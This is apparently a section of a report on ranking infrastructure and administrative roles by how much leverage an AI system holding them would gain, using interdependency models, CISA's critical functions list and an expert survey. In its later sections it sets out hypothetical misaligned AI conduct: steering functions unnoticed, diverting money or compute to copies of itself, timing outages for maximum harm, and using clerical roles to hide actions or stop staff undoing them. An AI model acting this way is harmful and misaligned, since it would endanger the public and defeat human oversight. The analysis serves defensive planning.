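| Decides claims and collects debts | Very high: most households pay tax or receive a benefit | Days if payments stop; years before courts end an unlawful pattern | Fair: an agency can repeat last month's payments for a while, but needs years to review old decisions |
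| Keeps identity, property or benefit records | Very high: everyone, and every organisation that relies on the records | Hours or days for one person; weeks for a country | Fair with a protected copy; very poor without one |

Public administration gives an AI system little leverage in an emergency that lasts a day, because most people can wait that long for a document or a decision. The system would gain leverage by influencing outcomes over months or years, as police officers, banks and employers carried out its decisions. The role is most dangerous when it includes keeping the records, because people would need those records to prove that a decision was false.

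## Ranking roles by how much depends on them

An AI system that stops one essential function can also stop others that it has no permission to control. For example, banks need communication lines to settle payments, and those lines need electricity. Engineers have long studied these dependencies, and their methods could be used to rank roles by how much damage each one's failure would do to everything else.

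### Four kinds of dependency

The usual terms come from Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly (2001), in *Identifying, understanding, and analyzing critical infrastructure interdependencies*. One of their cases is the communications satellite Galaxy 4, whose failure in 1998 silenced most of the pagers in the United States, including many doctors'. They distinguish four kinds of dependency, and a Penn State World Campus course on health care reproduces their examples:

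- Physical: one function needs something that another produces or delivers. A coal-fired power station needs the railway to bring its coal.
- Cyber: a function needs information that reaches it through computers and networks. A railway needs computer systems to manage the movement of its wagons.
- Geographic: one local event can damage both functions. If a power line and a fibre-optic cable hang under the same bridge, a fire there can cut both, although neither needs the other.
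- Logical: the link runs through something else, often people's decisions. When petrol is cheap, more holidaymakers drive and the roads fill up.

If a grid operator and a bank use the same AI model, a fault in the model could affect both at once, even if they have no dealings with each other. A map of who supplies whom would not show this shared dependence unless it included the AI supplier.

Logical dependencies are hard to measure because they work through people's choices. The Center for Infrastructure Protection & Homeland Security (2016) published a paper on how to include them in risk assessments. An AI system could use these dependencies to disrupt a function without access to its equipment. In September 2021, British drivers emptied many petrol stations after hearing that a few had closed for lack of deliveries. An AI system that ranks news could start a similar rush.

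### Following a loss from one function to the next

Haimes and Jiang (2001), in *Leontief-Based Model of Risk in Complex Interconnected Infrastructures*, turned dependencies into arithmetic. They adapted a method that the economist Wassily Leontief had developed to trace what industries buy from one another. Its basic equation is:

*q* = *Aq* + *c*

Here *c* lists the loss that each function suffers directly, and *q* lists each function's total loss once the effects have spread. Losses run from 0 (normal service) to 1 (no service). *A* is a table of dependencies. As Clavijo Mesa, Di Maio and Zio, in *Dynamic inoperability input-output modeling of a system of systems*, explain, each entry in *A* is the loss that one function would suffer if another failed completely. Solving for *q* gives:

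*q* = (*I* − *A*)⁻¹*c*

*I* is the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying *c* by (*I* − *A*)⁻¹ adds up the direct losses, the losses they cause, the losses those cause in turn, and so on.

In this invented example, a loss in telecoms causes a loss 0.1 times as large in power, because grid operators need communications. A loss in power causes a loss 0.5 times as large in telecoms. Payments lose 0.2 times any loss in power and 0.6 times any loss in telecoms. Neither power nor telecoms depends on payments.

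If power directly loses 0.2 of its output, telecoms lose half of that, or 0.1. Payments lose 0.04 because of the power cut and another 0.06 because of the telecoms failure. The telecoms failure also reduces power output by a further 0.01, which starts a second, much smaller round of losses. The table shows the final losses for each starting point, with sums calculated before rounding.

| Direct loss of 0.2 in | Power's loss | Telecoms' loss | Payments' loss | Sum | Days the outage lasts | Sum × days |
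|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 1 | 0.42 |
| Telecoms | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 1 | 0.36 |
| Payments | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 5 | 1.00 |

Power ranks first if we count only how far the loss spreads. But if payments take five days to restore and the others take one, payments rank first by a wide margin, and they take the lead once their outage lasts more than about 2.1 days. A function that few others need can therefore rank highest if it is slow to repair.

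The order of the other two can also change easily. If the telephone company buys better batteries and loses only 0.2 of any power loss instead of 0.5, the sum for power falls to 0.31 and the sum for telecoms to 0.35, so telecoms rank above power. Anyone who ranks real functions this way should check whether small changes to the entries in *A* reverse the result.

Clavijo Mesa and colleagues think fixed entries are unrealistic, so they let each entry change with the size of the failure. A telephone network can run on backup power with little disruption after a minor grid fault, but a complete blackout may stop it. How long the failure lasts also matters. During the Iberian blackout, mobile data kept working for about two hours and then stopped.

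A later version of the model includes repair:

*q*(*t* + 1) = *q*(*t*) − *Kq*(*t*) + *KAq*(*t*) + *Kc*(*t*)

*K* contains each function's recovery rate, the share of its loss that it repairs per time step. Clavijo Mesa and colleagues give the example of two infrastructures that normally take 14 and 21 days to restore, which gives daily rates of 0.33 and 0.22. In the invented example, if we start from the direct loss and add up what follows, daily recovery rates of 1, 1 and 0.2 would produce the same totals as the last column of the table.

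The model is attractive mainly because it takes little work to use. Crowther and Haimes (2005) recommend it for estimating economic losses from existing data, and the University of Virginia's *The Interdependence of Infrastructures has Big Implications* reports that Haimes's team took its figures from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis. But those figures record what industries buy from one another in normal times, which can badly understate how much one industry depends on another. Electricity is a small part of a telephone company's spending, for example, yet the company cannot run without it.

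Adding up the losses is also crude, because it treats losing a tenth of the payments system as equal to losing a tenth of the power supply. An analyst could give more weight to losses that kill people, but would then have to defend the weights. The method also gives impossible results in the worst cases. In the example, a complete loss of power produces a total power loss of 1.05, or 105% of the supply.

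### Sudden collapse in linked networks

In the input-output model, doubling the direct loss doubles the total loss. The physicist Sergey Buldyrev and colleagues found in 2010 that linked networks could behave very differently. They imagined two networks, such as a power grid and a communications network, in which every node (a power station or a router, say) needs a partner in the other. A node works only if its partner works and it is still connected to the main body of its own network.

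Damage can then pass back and forth. When some power stations fail, their partner routers stop. This cuts other routers off from the main network, so those stop too, and their partner power stations fail in turn.

Let *p* be the share of nodes that survive the initial damage, *k* the average number of links per node, and *S* the share that still work at the end. For large networks with random links, the results are:

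One network alone: *S* = *p*(1 − e^(−*kS*))

Two networks that depend on each other: *S* = *p*(1 − e^(−*kS*))²

The expression in brackets is the chance that a node is still connected to the main body of its network. The second equation squares it because the node's partner must also be connected. With four links per node, a single network shrinks gradually and keeps a main body until three-quarters of its nodes are removed. In the linked pair, removing 38 per cent of the nodes leaves about 37 per cent working, but removing 39 per cent leaves essentially none.

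Highly connected nodes, or hubs, normally help a network survive random damage. But according to Wikipedia's *Interdependent networks*, hubs can be a weakness when networks depend on each other, because a hub may rely on a poorly connected node in another network and fail when that node fails.

There is little evidence that real infrastructures collapse like this. Buldyrev and colleagues illustrated their model with the Italian blackout of 2003, but they assumed that every node always needs a partner. Real substations can keep running without communications, and many telephone masts have batteries. Three of them showed later in 2010 that the collapse becomes gradual if enough nodes can work alone.

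Mert Korkali and colleagues (2017) also used a simulation, but replaced the simple network with a more realistic model of how electricity flows. In all but the most extreme case they studied, closer links between the grid and communications made blackouts less severe, because operators could use the links to control a developing failure. The Iberian grid did collapse suddenly, but the failure spread through the grid, not back and forth between the grid and the telephone network.

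Buldyrev's result is still a useful warning about what happens when fallbacks disappear. An AI system that managed substations could make them depend more on communications, for instance by changing the settings that let them run alone, and people would not notice until the communications failed.

### The US list of critical functions

Governments also rank functions more simply, by listing the ones a country cannot do without. In 2019 the US agency CISA published a list of 55 National Critical Functions, whose "disruption, corruption, or dysfunction" would seriously harm the country's security, economy or public health. CISA divides them into four groups: connect, distribute, manage and supply.

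A list of functions, unlike a list of industries, can capture work that several industries share. Identity management, for example, has its own entry, although banks, cloud companies and government offices all do some of it. CISA also includes "corruption", which covers cases the input-output model cannot represent, where a function appears to work while someone misuses it.

However, the list does not rank its entries, so transmitting electricity appears alongside providing insurance. CISA also does not record who or what has permission to control each function. The list is most useful as a checklist. For each of the 55 functions, officials could ask which AI systems can stop it and which could misuse it unnoticed.

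### What 272 experts thought was vulnerable

Another way to rank functions is to ask specialists. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts on AI risk from 37 countries. It used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. The study ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

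The experts rated how vulnerable 14 sectors were to 24 risks, including fraud, loss of privacy, cyberattacks and AI systems that pursue their own goals. They rated three sectors as most vulnerable overall:

- information, which includes telecommunications, broadcasting and data processing
- finance and insurance
- national security

Participants rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. Saeri and colleagues warn that experts who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than those who don't. The sectors are also broad. One includes power companies, shops and freight firms, so the results cannot show whether electricity matters more than logistics.

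Vulnerability is also different from leverage. Saeri and colleagues define a sector's vulnerability as a combination of exposure (how much it uses or depends on AI) and sensitivity (how badly it would suffer if something went wrong). Leverage is what an AI system in that sector could do to everyone else. For example, a small hospital is extremely vulnerable to a power cut, but an AI system that books its appointments cannot cause one.

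In the invented example, if power, telecoms and payments each directly lose 0.2 at the same time, the total losses are 0.44 for payments, 0.32 for telecoms and 0.23 for power. Payments are therefore the most vulnerable and power the least. Ranking the functions by how much loss each one causes, before allowing for repair time, gives exactly the reverse order.

The survey's results for AI infrastructure providers, the companies that supply computing, cloud services or data for AI, show the same problem. The experts rated them among the least vulnerable of seven types of organisation, typically 2 out of 5. One participant disagreed and called them extremely vulnerable to AI systems that pursue their own goals, because controlling computing resources would help such a system become more capable. Another pointed out that so many organisations depend on a few cloud companies that a breakdown in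 governance could spread to all of them. Both participants were describing leverage. The low rating is a reasonable answer to the survey's question about vulnerability, but it doesn't show that a role in a cloud company is safe to delegate.

Some experts gave reasons that bear on leverage. One said the most vulnerable sectors are those where AI is part of critical decisions and a failure has immediate, large-scale consequences. A survey would be more useful for ranking roles if it had separate questions about what an AI system in each sector could stop and how soon people could stop that system.

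### Links that shared AI models create

Thapa and colleagues review research on advanced AI in critical infrastructure and include AI itself among the dependencies they map. Operators in different industries may share a model, a cloud service, a source of documents or an update channel. A fault or tampering in one shared component could affect them all, even if their equipment has no physical connection. They recommend that each operator keep an inventory of these components, but the tools for making one are still immature.

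Software can also carry an error between functions that would otherwise be separate. In one chain the review describes, a corrupted forecast leads to a bad decision about which power plants should run. That decision triggers protective relays, and the resulting outage spreads to other systems. AI systems meant to protect equipment could make the problem worse by reacting to each other's corrections.

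Thapa and colleagues argue that failures in physical systems spread over hours, which gives operators time to respond, while failures in AI systems could spread at the speed of software. This contrast is too sharp, because the Iberian grid collapsed in under half a minute with no known involvement of AI. But they make a good suggestion to measure the time until a problem is contained, which matters to operators. Research on AI security mostly judges detection methods by measures such as accuracy and running speed. Containment also requires checking the alert, deciding who has authority, acting, and confirming that the action worked, so a warning that arrives in one second helps little if the right manager takes three hours to approve a shutdown.

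There is little evidence on failures that spread through AI. Of the 226 sources in the review, only 23 dealt with spread between systems, compared with 157 on new abilities to attack or defend. These counts reflect what researchers have written about, not how often failures happen. The review also covers attackers who use or tamper with AI more than AI systems that act against their operators on their own. An operator has good reason to record its shared components now, but nobody can yet reliably quantify the links between systems.

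### Steering, timing and changing permissions

The input-output model measures lost output, so an AI system that steers a function while keeping it running scores zero. The system could send money to an accomplice or give computing power to copies of itself without changing *q*. Buldyrev's networks have the same limitation, because each node either works or fails.

Safety engineers have a method that fits steering better. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere et al., 2025) applies it to AI. Analysts decide which losses they want to prevent, then map who controls what and look for instructions that would be unsafe in particular circumstances. Because the method does not start from broken parts, it can reveal harm that occurs while every component works as designed. For example, an instruction to delay a payment is harmless on most days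 but dangerous if a hospital is waiting for the money to buy oxygen. The paper works through only a simple arrangement and leaves systems with several AI agents for later.

Estimates based on past outages also miss the effect of deliberate timing. Accidents happen on arbitrary days, so these estimates reflect average conditions, but a misaligned system could choose the worst day. Suppose a payments outage does 1 unit of harm on 360 days of the year and 20 units on each of the five days before large benefit payments. An outage on a random day would do about 1.3 units of harm on average, while one timed for the worst day would do 20, or about 16 times as much. People can reduce this advantage by allowing fewer automated changes on the days when a failure would do the most harm.

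Permissions also change much faster than dependencies. If a water company first lets an AI system read data from its pumps and a few months later lets it change the settings, the system gains a great deal of leverage, but the company's place in a ranking of functions stays the same. The most detailed US input-output tables appear about every five years, and even the Delphi study describes what experts thought in late 2025. An organisation would need to review an AI system's leverage whenever it granted a new permission, which might be every month.

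### Several roles at once

An AI system that holds two roles may have more leverage than the two roles would give it separately. The input-output model does not capture this because it adds the losses. In the invented example, direct losses of 0.2 in both power and telecoms produce a combined loss of 0.78 if each outage lasts a day. But engineers need telephones to restore power, and telephone companies need power to restore service, so a double failure could last longer. If it lasts three days, the total is 2.35, three times as much.

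A system may use the second role to hide what it did in the first, or to keep people from undoing it, without causing any further damage. The pairs below are hypothetical.

| One role | A second role | What the second role adds |
|---|---|---|
| Switches power lines | Sorts control-room alarms | Operators do not learn which lines the system has switched |
| Freezes suspicious bank accounts | Manages bank staff's logins | Staff cannot get in to release the accounts |
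| Allocates a scarce medicine | Summarises hospitals' complaints for officials | Each shortage looks like a local problem |
| Keeps a benefits register | Answers the public's questions | People who ask about a false record hear that it is correct |

Each permission in the table could look reasonable to the manager who approved it. The second role in each pair is mostly clerical, so a company that assessed it alone might give it little scrutiny. A company would also have many combinations to check, because the seven groups of roles in the preceding sections form 21 pairs and 35 sets of three, before counting the different versions of each role.

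A company can prevent some dangerous combinations of roles by separating duties, as banks do when one employee prepares a payment and another approves it. With AI systems, the two jobs should go to different models. Even different models share some errors, so a person or a simple fixed rule is a safer choice for the most important checks.

No single company can see combinations of roles that span several organisations. One copy of a model might help run a power grid while another works for the telephone company that the grid's engineers rely on. Even if each company separated duties perfectly internally, copies that cooperated would together hold both roles. Only someone who knew which model each company used could spot the combination, and regulators could get that information by requiring operators of essential services to report it.
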